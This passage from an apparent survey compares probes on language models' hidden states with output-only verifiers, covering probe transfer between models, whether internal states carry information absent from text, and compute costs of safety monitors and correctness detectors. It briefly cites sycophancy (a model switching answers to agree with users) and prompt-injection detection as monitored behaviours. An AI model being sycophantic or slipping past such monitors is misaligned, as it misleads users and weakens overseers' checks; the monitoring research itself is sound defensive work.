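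The choice of sentences can matter more than the choice of map. Alpman and Altun trained probes to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the input, on one dataset and tested them on another. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages raised the transferred mean-shift probe's score from 0.78 to 0.89. Logistic probes did better on this task, rising from 0.83 to 0.94. On TruthfulQA, using unlabelled texts from the task itself raised the score from 0.81 to 0.86.

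### Labels about the prompt and labels about the model

All four of those tasks concern the input: whether a request is harmful or a problem is hard doesn't depend on which model receives it. Many detectors have to predict the generator's behaviour, and Alpman and Altun had less success with this. They tested sycophancy, labelling a prompt as positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user's stated view. Mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 on their own model to 0.71 after transfer, and logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

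Some of this loss comes from differences in the models' behavior, not their coordinates. If two models give in on different prompts, a probe that has learned when the first gives in will be wrong about the second. To measure this, Alpman and Altun scored the probe's output on the source model against that model's labels and against the target's labels for the same prompts. They then moved the probe to the target and scored it again.

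On prompts where the user's view went against both models, the mean-shift probe scored 0.91 against the source model's labels and 0.80 against the target's. It still scored 0.80 after the move, so the rotation lost almost nothing. Almost all of the drop from 0.91 came from differences in the two models' behavior, which matched on only 70 percent of these prompts. On the full set of prompts, however, about 69 percent of the loss came from the move. The test covers only four models and 32 claims, so the exact split between these two sources of loss is uncertain.

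The results from Bakker and Louizos don't fit a simple division between prompts and behaviour. Their probes predicting which option a model would choose scored at least 98.3 after transfer from a chosen source, even on TruthfulQA, where the models picked the correct option only 69 percent of the time. A probe that only recognised the correct option would have scored far lower, so the transferred probe must have detected the target model's own choice. This is probably easy because the model is about to write the letter, so its hidden state must already determine which one.

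The MATH probes also predict behaviour, in this case whether the model will solve the problem. Their success may be partly explained by models tending to find the same problems hard, since a probe for difficulty would then work on all of them. This can't be the full explanation, because a difficulty probe should also have worked on GPT-OSS-20B, where transfer failed.

Whether a label concerns the prompt or the model is therefore only a first guide to whether a detector will transfer. A behaviour label can transfer when the models behave alike or when the hidden state already represents the behaviour prominently. Neither condition seems to hold for sycophancy. Anyone moving such a detector needs labels from the target model, at least to check the result.

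### The two methods on the same test

Alpman and Altun also ran the all-layer method of Bakker and Louizos on their own models and tasks. Both methods used the same 600 SQuAD sentences. The table gives median AUROC over the four main tasks.

| Method | Logistic probe | Mean-shift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation at 60 percent depth | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| Angles, all layers joined | 0.712 | 0.706 |
| Angles, all layers joined after equalising their lengths | 0.735 | not reported |
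| Angles at 60 percent depth | 0.744 | not reported |

The rotation clearly performed better. Alpman and Altun found that the angle-based probes scored between 0.75 and 0.98 on the models they were trained on, so the loss occurred in transfer. Scaling the layers' hidden states to equal length helped a little, which suggests that a few layers dominate when the raw hidden states are joined, and these layers may differ between models. Using a single layer helped slightly more.

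However, the comparison is less fair to the angles than it looks. Bakker and Louizos take their anchors from the task's own training questions. An angle-based probe uses only distances to the anchors, so if all the anchors are neutral prose, harmful and harmless requests may lie at similar distances from all of them. Bakker and Louizos found some evidence for this in their safety tests, where transfer was weaker in the direction where the new prompts lay farther from the anchors. A rotation depends less on the topic of the sentences because it keeps the full hidden state within the directions those sentences span. Anchors from the task would probably narrow the gap, but the published results don't show by how much.

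The rotation is the better choice for a user who has only general text. The angle-based method's one practical advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a layer. A bad choice of layer lowered the rotated TruthfulQA probe's score by 0.15.

### Maps that need training

Another approach is to train the translation along with the detector. ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector from 2025, gives each generator a linear adapter that converts its hidden states into a common format, which a shared network then reads. Its developers trained the shared network on labelled data from several models, so a new generator needs only a new adapter. But training that adapter requires labels from the new generator. *ActMap* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty, froze the adapter and used ACT-ViT without those labels, and the results were close to chance. A small amount of training on the new generator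 might have improved them.

A map can also learn from unlabelled text alone. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two maps at once, one from the smaller model's hidden states to the larger's and one back. Each map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds an offset. If a and b are the two models' hidden states for the same token, the training loss is

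|T↑(a) − b|² + |T↓(b) − a|² + α|T↓(T↑(a)) − a|² + α|T↑(T↓(b)) − b|²

up to constant factors. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's state. The last two, weighted by α, make a round trip return to its starting point.

Chen and colleagues reuse a smaller model's probe on a larger model by mapping the larger model's hidden states into the smaller model's space and applying the probe there. They tried this with Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small models trained on the same data. Across eight yes-or-no tasks, the reused probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The map is linear apart from the offset, so a developer can fold it into the probe, as with the rotation.

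These maps are unrestricted, like the ridge regressions that did worse than a rotation in Alpman and Altun's tests. The results are compatible, since two models from one family with the same training data should be easier to match than Llama and Gemma. Even within a family, the match is imperfect. When Chen and colleagues ran text through the first layers of Gemma-2-2B and then the last layers of Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 3.28, higher than for either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). They also transferred steering vectors, which a developer adds to hidden states to change the language of a reply, and these worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

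### One detector for a family of models

Gnosis, a detector that estimates whether a whole answer is correct, transfers between related models without a separate map. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built it with about 5 million parameters. It reads the last layer's hidden states and the attention weights from every head, and reduces both to a fixed size:

1. It averages the sequence of hidden states down to a set number of positions, such as 192, however long the answer is. A small network then summarises them in one vector.
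2. It shrinks each head's table of attention weights to a fixed grid, such as 256 by 256. For each grid, it computes features such as how spread out the attention is and how much of it falls on nearby tokens.
3. It arranges these features by layer and head, and a second small network combines them into another vector.
4. It joins the two vectors and converts them into a probability that the answer is correct.

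Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to larger Qwen3 models. The table compares the AUROC of Gnosis with that of Skywork, an output-only verifier with 8 billion parameters, on the version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning.

| Test | Gnosis trained on Qwen3-4B | Gnosis trained on Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork |
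|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trivia | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic questions | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

On Qwen3-8B, the transferred detector scored 0.84 on trivia and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, within 0.02 of a detector trained on that model. The labels describe the model's behaviour, so this result is more impressive than transferring a detector of harmful prompts would be.

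The attention half of the design helps explain why the detector transfers between models. Attention weights link positions in the text, and rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged, so an attention grid has the same meaning in any model. Models can differ in their numbers of layers and heads, but step 3 pools over both. If related models attend in similar ways when they are unsure, a detector trained on one should detect the same pattern in another.

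In the hidden-state half, averaging over positions fixes the length of the input but not its width, and the same detector judged Qwen3-4B, with 2,560 numbers per hidden state, and Qwen3-8B, with 4,096. Averaging also does not correct for differences in coordinates. The loss on Qwen3-4B was 0.03 on both trivia and maths. If the transferred detector relied only on attention, the loss should have been larger on trivia, where Ghasemabadi and Niu found that hidden states provide most of the signal. Testing the detector with each half switched off would show what it relies on.

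Ghasemabadi and Niu say that transfer works best when the models also write in a similar style, for example from one reasoning model to another. They don't expect Gnosis to work on unrelated architectures. Gnosis can therefore cover several sizes of one model family with one training run, whereas a rotation or a set of anchors can connect different families.

### What a transferred probe is worth

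The main objection to carrying detectors between models is that a simple probe can be trained on the target model with few labels. Alpman and Altun trained these native probes on small numbers of labelled examples and measured how many it took to match a transferred mean-shift probe. The table gives AUROC from one run, with the label equivalents from that run and from their main analysis.

| Task | Transferred, no labels | Native, 4 labels | Native, 16 labels | Native, 64 labels | Labels needed to match | Same, main analysis |
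|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 6 | 4 or fewer |
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 28 | 19 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 13 | 21 |
| MATH-500 | 0.778 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.780 | 53 | 57 |

The two sets of equivalents differ because the native curves are nearly flat in places, so a tiny change in AUROC shifts the equivalent by many labels. In both sets, a transferred probe was worth at most about 57 labels, which one person could produce in an afternoon. Averaging probes from several source families raised that value to 6 labels on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and over 64 on the other two tasks.

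A transferred probe might still be a useful starting point that a few target labels could correct. Alpman and Altun tried this with up to 16 labels. The corrected probe clearly beat both the transferred probe alone and a native one on only one task, TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.834 with 16 labels.

Often a developer needs no new labels. If the original labelled prompts still exist, the developer can run them through the new model and train a native probe on the resulting hidden states. Alpman and Altun recommend this over transfer whenever the texts are available. This weakens the third position, because transfer works most reliably for labels about the prompt, which remain valid for every new model. Labels about behaviour have to be collected again, but transfer is less dependable for them.

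Retraining isn't possible if the owner has deleted the training texts, if privacy or compliance rules prevent the texts from leaving a particular system, or if they belong to an outside vendor that supplies only the probe. A rapid upgrade can also leave the new model without a probe until a native one is ready. Transfer can produce a working detector in these cases if someone can run the anchor texts through both models.

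If the old model is still running, its probe can also provide the labels for training a new one. The developer runs unlabelled texts through both models and trains the new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores. Alpman and Altun found that this worked as well as a rotation when the texts came from the task itself (0.903 against 0.902 over the four tasks), but worse when they were SQuAD sentences (0.850 against 0.878). The developer also has to train each new probe separately, while one rotation can move every probe at that layer.

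The case for transfer is strongest when a behaviour label is expensive to collect and models agree on it. The MATH probes of Bakker and Louizos come closest, since they matched native probes on hidden states without any of the 2,000 labelled solutions. But a program could have checked the answers, so transfer mostly saved the compute needed to generate them.

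## Do internal states hold information that the text lacks?

A user who picks an output-only verifier pays more for each check than one who picks a detector that reads the generator's internal states. The user also loses accuracy, but only if those states hold useful information that the answer's text lacks.

In a trivial sense, internal states always hold more information than the text, such as the probabilities of tokens that the generator didn't choose. But the generator computes its hidden states from the text and its own weights, so any information they add must come from those weights. A verifier has its own weights, which may work just as well. For example, a verifier that can add can check that 5 + 9 + 8 = 22 without access to the generator's uncertainty.

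The claim that internal states hold extra information can therefore mean three different things:

1. The information is absent from the text, so even the best possible reader would judge the answer less well without the internal states.
2. The information is in the text but costly to extract. A large verifier can find it and a small one can't.
3. The information concerns the generator's own knowledge, such as whether it recalled a fact or guessed. Another model's hidden states wouldn't show this, even if that model read the same text.

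Comparing a probe with a larger text verifier shows whether the information is in the text but takes more compute to extract. Comparing the probe with one on another model's hidden states shows whether the information concerns the generator's own knowledge. Showing that the text lacks the information is hardest, because someone could always build a better text verifier.

### Small verifiers with different inputs

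*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) makes the most controlled comparison of inputs. Its verifier, also called HSRM, has about 2 million parameters. It takes the generator's last-layer hidden state just before each step boundary, such as a line break, passes this short sequence through two Transformer layers and gives the whole solution one score. Its only training labels are whether each final answer was right.

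HSRM learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. For every pair of a right solution i and a wrong solution j, with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

and training minimises the average over all such pairs. Suppose two right solutions score 2 and 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The two pairs give 0.13 and 0.31, an average of 0.22. If the wrong solution scored 3 instead, the average would be 1.72. The loss puts no pressure on the order of the two right solutions.

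It also does not reward HSRM for recognising a hard problem, because adding the same amount to every score for a problem leaves the differences unchanged. This avoids a weakness of LiLaVe, whose scores seemed to partly reflect difficulty. When Li and Zhu switched to ordinary cross-entropy, which treats each solution separately, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.9 to 83.9 percent.

For the comparison of inputs, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 64 training solutions to each of 500 GSM8K problems. Each verifier then chose among eight solutions to each of 819 other problems. The AUROC here compares only solutions to the same problem.

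| Verifier's input | Parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 2.56 million | 82.23% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 2.12 million | 86.11% | 0.691 |
| Hidden state at each step, last layer | 2.12 million | 86.32% | 0.714 |
| Hidden state at each step, last four layers | 3.69 million | 86.86% | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states, last four layers | 4.77 million | 86.23% | 0.707 |

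The text verifier ranked solutions only slightly better than chance. The text does contain the information needed, since a person can check a school maths problem by reading it. But the text verifier started from random weights and had to learn both English and arithmetic from 32,000 solutions, while the other verifiers received vectors from a generator with 1.7 billion parameters that had already processed the same text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the information is hard to extract from the text. A pretrained text verifier of the generator's size would better test whether the text lacks the information.

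Combining text and hidden states brought no gain, and the small drop from 86.86 to 86.23 percent is within the variation between random seeds. The text half of the combined verifier had probably learned as little as the text verifier did alone, so the result does not show that hidden states make the text redundant.

Larger text verifiers did better. One with 55 million parameters still beat HSRM in only one of 16 combinations of generator and dataset. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was about level with HSRM on GSM8K and ahead on three harder maths datasets, most clearly on problems from the AIME competition. It was trained on far more labelled solutions than HSRM, so its lead doesn't come from size alone.

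Li and Zhu also tried simple scores that need no training, based on token probabilities or length. For each of the 16 combinations, they picked the best simple score after seeing the results. HSRM beat that score in 12 combinations, by at most 2.4 points, and lost in two. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the best simple score measured how much the generator's uncertainty varied from token to token. It reached 83.2 percent, one point above the small text verifier but below HSRM.

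### A language model reading the same words

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) includes the control that HSRM lacks. The generator, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It answered logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a set of facts and rules. A linear probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

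The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the generator's token probabilities. Some of the probe's performance came from detecting hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 such pairs.

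A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe, both across questions and within these pairs. The early signs of a wrong answer were therefore largely present in the text, for a reader able to detect them. This again supports the claim that extracting the information takes a lot of compute, and this time the experiment included a large text reader. The result covers one generator and one kind of synthetic puzzle, and the same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive because the generator got nearly every problem right.

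### Adding a probe's score to a PRM's

If a strong PRM already extracts everything useful from a solution, adding a probe's score shouldn't help it. Ni and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression on 200 training questions, using the PRM's and ReProbe's scores for each step as inputs. The table gives PR-AUC for finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions.

| Detector | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
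|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe alone | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K alone | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
| The same PRM with the probe | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
| The same PRM with the probe | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

The combination beat both of its parts in all six tests, by between 0.008 and 0.061 over the PRM alone. The extra fitting can't explain this, because rescaling a single score leaves the steps in the same order and so doesn't change PR-AUC. The gains are also probably not the largest available, since Ni and colleagues used an attention probe here and their hidden-state probes were better at finding wrong steps. (They list this probe as trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, but its scores match those they give elsewhere for the probe trained on the generator's own labels.)

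Ni and colleagues conclude that the two detectors are complementary because the PRM contributes outside knowledge and the probe contributes the generator's confidence. That is plausible, but averaging two imperfect detectors often helps even when both read the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging the two PRMs would have shown how much of the gain to expect from this effect alone. The test does show that a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on maths misses something a probe can supply. A stronger text verifier might find it too, so the result doesn't settle whether the information is absent from the text or only hard to extract from it.

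### Judging one's own answers and another model's

The main evidence against private information comes from *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned language models to predict whether an answer is correct. The predictor receives the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer, and its score is the probability it gives to the word "yes". If a model had special access to its own reliability, it should predict its own correctness better than another model can.

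Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same width and depth. Each model learned to predict its own correctness and the other's on MMLU questions. In one version, the predictor received only the question, so it couldn't check the answer. The table gives AUROC.

| Model that answers | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
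| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer available, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the material. With only the question, the two were equally good at predicting Llama's success, but Qwen was slightly better at predicting its own.

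Xiao and colleagues mostly compare accuracies, which hide that advantage. Llama predicted its own success from the question alone with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. But Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The AUROC figures, which are more informative, show no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In a further test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models tested, and it judged each of the other four better than that model judged itself.

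Since self-knowledge seemed to matter little, Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor for eight generators by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded answers from each. They compared it with eight specialised copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on one generator's answers. Across the generators, the general predictor averaged 82.9 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.866, against 80.7 percent and 0.825 for the specialised ones. Its AUROC was higher for every generator.

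The predictor also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. Its AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors performed equally well. The predictor transferred less well to new subject matter. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the TriviaQA predictor. Adjusting the probabilities with 5 percent of the TriviaQA data removed most of this difference.

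Part of the predictor's skill came from the wording of the answers, since it did markedly worse when given only the letter of the chosen option rather than the full response. A generator that writes "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4" reveals some of its uncertainty in the text, where any verifier can read it. Removing the generator's name from the letter-only version lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 76.3 percent but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model wrote the answer helped less than knowing the subject.

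Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that carries over between models and doesn't rely on introspection. Their results are good evidence for a portable text verifier, since a new generator needed no labels of its own. They are weaker evidence about hidden states, because the general predictor and the specialised ones all read text. The general predictor's lead of 0.041 in AUROC shows the value of a larger and more varied record without showing that internal signals are worthless. A model fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no" about itself may also fail to use information that a probe on its hidden states would find. The plain-language summary of *Generalized Correctness Models* on the conference's website limits the finding to "several settings we test".

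### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether hidden states hold information that the text lacks in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the hidden state at each question's last token, before any answer. Each probe predicted whether one particular model would answer correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or another model's.

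On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were usually no better at predicting whether it would answer correctly than the best of the other models' hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison hides private information, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the maths problems. If Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma answers a question correctly, they also predict that Llama probably does, even though they contain nothing about Llama.

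Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead was near zero in early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. They suggest that this is where a model retrieves what it knows about a subject. On maths, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

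This is the best support for the claim about the generator's own knowledge. The difference between subjects makes sense, because whether a model remembers an obscure fact depends on its training, while a hard maths problem is hard for most models. But the effect is small. With a larger fourth model among the outside readers, the original three models' lead on factual questions was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. This lead probably also overstates what a user would gain, because on these questions any sign that the outside model itself would succeed is misleading. A user faces the full mix of questions, where the lead mostly disappeared.

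### Errors that the generator repeats

A detector that measures uncertainty misses wrong answers that the generator gives with high confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took the generator's most probable answer to a question, sampled 15 more with some randomness, and classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

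Methods that treat agreement between samples as a sign of truth failed on self-consistent errors. One of them, semantic entropy, had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. Probes on the generator's hidden states did much better, but they too were weaker on these errors. Across four generators and two datasets, they scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. For a fair comparison, Tan and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of error and the same number of right answers.

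Other models often don't share these errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama3.1-70B to make the same one consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore built a cross-model probe:

1. Give the question and the generator's answer to a second language model, the verifier.
2. Take the verifier's hidden state at the last token and train a probe on it to recognise wrong answers.
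3. Combine its score with that of an ordinary probe on the generator:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on validation data. Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 across all eight combinations of generator and dataset. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the gains were 0.05 to 0.10.

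Tan and colleagues also varied the verifier for one generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on self-consistent errors in science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight λ on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

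A 3-billion-parameter verifier that read only the answer did nearly as well as a detector that read the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote it. When those hidden states were combined with the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best weight on the verifier was 1, so the hidden states contributed nothing. To catch these errors, a detector needs knowledge that the generator lacks. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claims that the text lacks the information and that the generator's own knowledge plays a special role. It fits the claim that extracting the information from the text takes a lot of computation, since the larger verifiers found more of it.

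When λ is 1, the cross-model probe reads only the verifier's hidden states, so it counts as an output-only verifier and could check a closed model's answers. But Tan and colleagues trained a new probe for each generator's answers, so their results don't show whether one trained probe would work for all of the generators.

A second model can help even without a probe. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a method that compares the generator's sampled answers with those of a verifier model, and reports gains even when the verifier is weaker than the generator. To save computation, the method uses the verifier only when the generator's own answers agree moderately. It would therefore miss self-consistent errors, because the verifier isn't used when the generator's answers all agree.

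### Decisions the generator makes

All of these experiments test for correctness, which may be an unfavourable target for detectors that read internal states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares it with another target, whether a model that lacks an answer will refuse or invent one. A model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on facts outside the model. But the model itself determines whether it refuses or invents an answer, so its late hidden states must encode that choice in some form.

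The paper's results on correctness are consistent with this. Over all questions, hidden states improved predictions by 2.4 percentage points over the best predictor using only prompt features, which is within the test's noise. That predictor used each question's category, which already accounted for most of the difference between easy and hard questions. For decisions such as refusal, the generator's weights determine the outcome, and another model may respond differently to the same prompt. A text verifier can detect a refusal once the generator has written it, so a probe's advantage is predicting it beforehand.

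## What each approach costs

A ready-made output-only verifier costs less to set up than an internal detector but more to run on each answer, so which is cheaper overall depends mainly on how many answers a user will check before replacing the generator.

### Operations per check

For each token it reads, a language model multiplies nearly every one of its weights by a number and adds the product to a total. That makes two operations per parameter, so reading a text takes about

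operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

A process reward model (PRM) with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to score a 1,000-token solution. A detector with 9.8 million parameters, about the size of an uncertainty head, needs 2 × 10¹⁰ operations if it processes every token, roughly 700 times fewer.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, add a term for attention. With N parameters, m layers, hidden states of d numbers and S tokens, they estimate

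operations = S × (2N + 2mdS)

For Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 tokens, the first part comes to 1.6 × 10¹³ operations and the attention part to 2.6 × 10¹¹, less than 2 percent of the total. But the attention part grows with the square of the length, and the two parts are equal at about 61,000 tokens. The shorter formula therefore understates the compute needed to reread very long conversations.

Some probes are far smaller than 9.8 million parameters. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious harm. Their best design has two vectors of 8,192 weights, one to set how much each token counts and one to compute what it contributes. They estimate that it needs 16,384 operations per token, about a millionth of what Llama 3.1 8B would need to read the same text. On outside test sets, the probe's average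 AUROC was above 0.91. It beat text monitors built on models with 1 billion parameters and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, but not a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B or a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

Replacing a detector that uses 1/700 of the verifier's compute with one that uses 1/1,000,000 saves almost nothing, because the larger detector already uses so little. A developer can therefore choose between the two detectors based on accuracy.

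How much a verifier adds to total compute also depends on the generator's size. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to write 1,000 tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter PRM nearly doubles the total. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the same PRM adds 10 percent. The compute objection to text verifiers is therefore strongest for small generators, unless larger generators need larger verifiers to catch their errors.

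### Memory and delay

At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter PRM takes up 14 GB, more than a sixth of an 80 GB GPU. An uncertainty head with 10 million parameters takes up 40 MB even at four bytes each. A GPU that serves a language model also needs memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress, and a PRM on the same GPU would leave less memory for this cache.

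A PRM's single pass over a finished solution takes a fraction of a second. Assuming a prompted judge takes 20 milliseconds per token, 500 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by ten seconds. An internal detector can score each token as the generator produces it, so a provider can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, timed several detectors on short descriptions of possible rule violations. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, each with 8 billion parameters, took 31.9 and 45.3 milliseconds per case. SIREN, which has 14 million parameters and reads hidden states, took 8.4 milliseconds. GradSafe also uses a model's internals and needs no training, but it took 200 milliseconds because it computes gradients, which requires running the model backwards as well as forwards.

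Attention probes look as if they should slow down as a conversation grows, because they give every token a weight that depends on all the others. Kramár and colleagues show how to avoid this. If token j has an attention score sⱼ and a value vⱼ, the probe's output after n tokens is

(e^s₁ v₁ + … + e^sₙ vₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

The software only has to keep the top and bottom sums. Suppose they are 16 and 4, which gives an output of 4. A new token with a score of 0 and a value of −1 adds −1 to the top and 1 to the bottom, so the output becomes 15/5, or 3. The work per token stays the same no matter how long the conversation gets.

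### When a detector pays for itself

Let F be the cost of preparing a detector for one generator, and let c_v and c_p be the costs of one check by the verifier and by the detector. After n checks, a user with a ready-made verifier has spent n × c_v, and a user with a detector has spent F + n × c_p. The two are equal when

n = F / (c_v − c_p)

As an illustration, assume that a GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. These are round numbers, and actual prices and speeds vary widely. Take F as $2,000, close to the higher of the two labelling bills reported for ReProbe. For a 1,000-token solution:

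1. The 7-billion-parameter PRM takes 1.4 × 10¹³ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 0.035 seconds, which costs about $0.0000194.
2. The 9.8-million-parameter detector takes about 0.00005 seconds, which costs about $0.00000003.
3. The saving per check is therefore about $0.0000194, and $2,000 divided by this is about 103 million checks.

The table repeats the calculation for other verifiers and for F = $100, roughly the labelling bill for an uncertainty head.

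| Size of verifier | Break-even at F = $2,000 | Break-even at F = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 billion checks | 61 million checks |
| 7 billion parameters | 103 million checks | 5.2 million checks |
| 70 billion parameters | 10 million checks | 0.5 million checks |

The measured time for Llama Guard 3 gives a similar break-even point. At $2 an hour, 31.9 milliseconds costs $0.0000177, so a detector that cost $2,000 would break even after about 113 million checks. The cases that Sadhu and colleagues timed were probably shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the guard was processing fewer tokens a second than the illustration assumes. At that speed, longer solutions would cost more to verify, and the detector would break even after fewer checks.

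By this measure, a researcher who wants to check 10,000 solutions should download a PRM. Running it would cost about 20 cents, so even a $100 detector could not save enough to pay for itself. A service that handles millions of answers a day would recover $2,000 spent on a detector within weeks or months.

A verifier used to search among answers reaches the break-even point after fewer questions. In best-of-10, it reads ten solutions per question, so 103 million checks correspond to about 10 million questions. In the version of beam search that Ni and colleagues used, the verifier has to score 25 continuations at every step. Even if it reuses its earlier computation and reads only the new tokens, it reads about 25 times as much text as the final solution contains, which lowers the break-even point to about 4 million questions.

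The calculation also assumes that the user keeps the GPU busy. At 0.035 seconds per check, one GPU could handle about 103,000 checks an hour. A user who checks only 1,000 answers an hour but needs each result immediately may have to keep a GPU running for the verifier all the time. The detector's $2,000 would pay for 1,000 hours of that GPU time, so the detector would break even in six weeks, after only a million checks. A user who can wait could save the answers and check them in batches, which would restore the original break-even figure.

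Detectors are less economical for a company that uses several models. With eight models, the company would pay F eight times, and each model would have to reach the break-even point separately. If the company replaces a model after 90 days, a $2,000 detector pays off only if that model produces about 1.1 million answers a day, and a $100 detector only if it produces about 57,000. Users who shared a detector could split F.

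The text verifier has an advantage in this calculation because someone else has already trained it. If the user has to train both, F should be the difference between the two preparation costs, which may be small or negative. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes and text monitors on the same synthetic conversations. Training the probes took up to two hours on an A100 GPU, after the hidden states had been computed on two H100s. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B as a text monitor took about two hours on an H100, which is faster than an A100. With the same labels and similar training costs, the probe would be cheaper almost from the first check.

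### Development costs beyond the first training run

Training a probe can take very few labelled examples. Sadhu and colleagues built a mean-shift probe from ten compliant and ten violating cases, and used further labelled cases to choose the layer and the cut-off. After fine-tuning the monitored model, they needed only ten new pairs to rebuild the probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe trained on synthetic data clearly improved when they added 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used.

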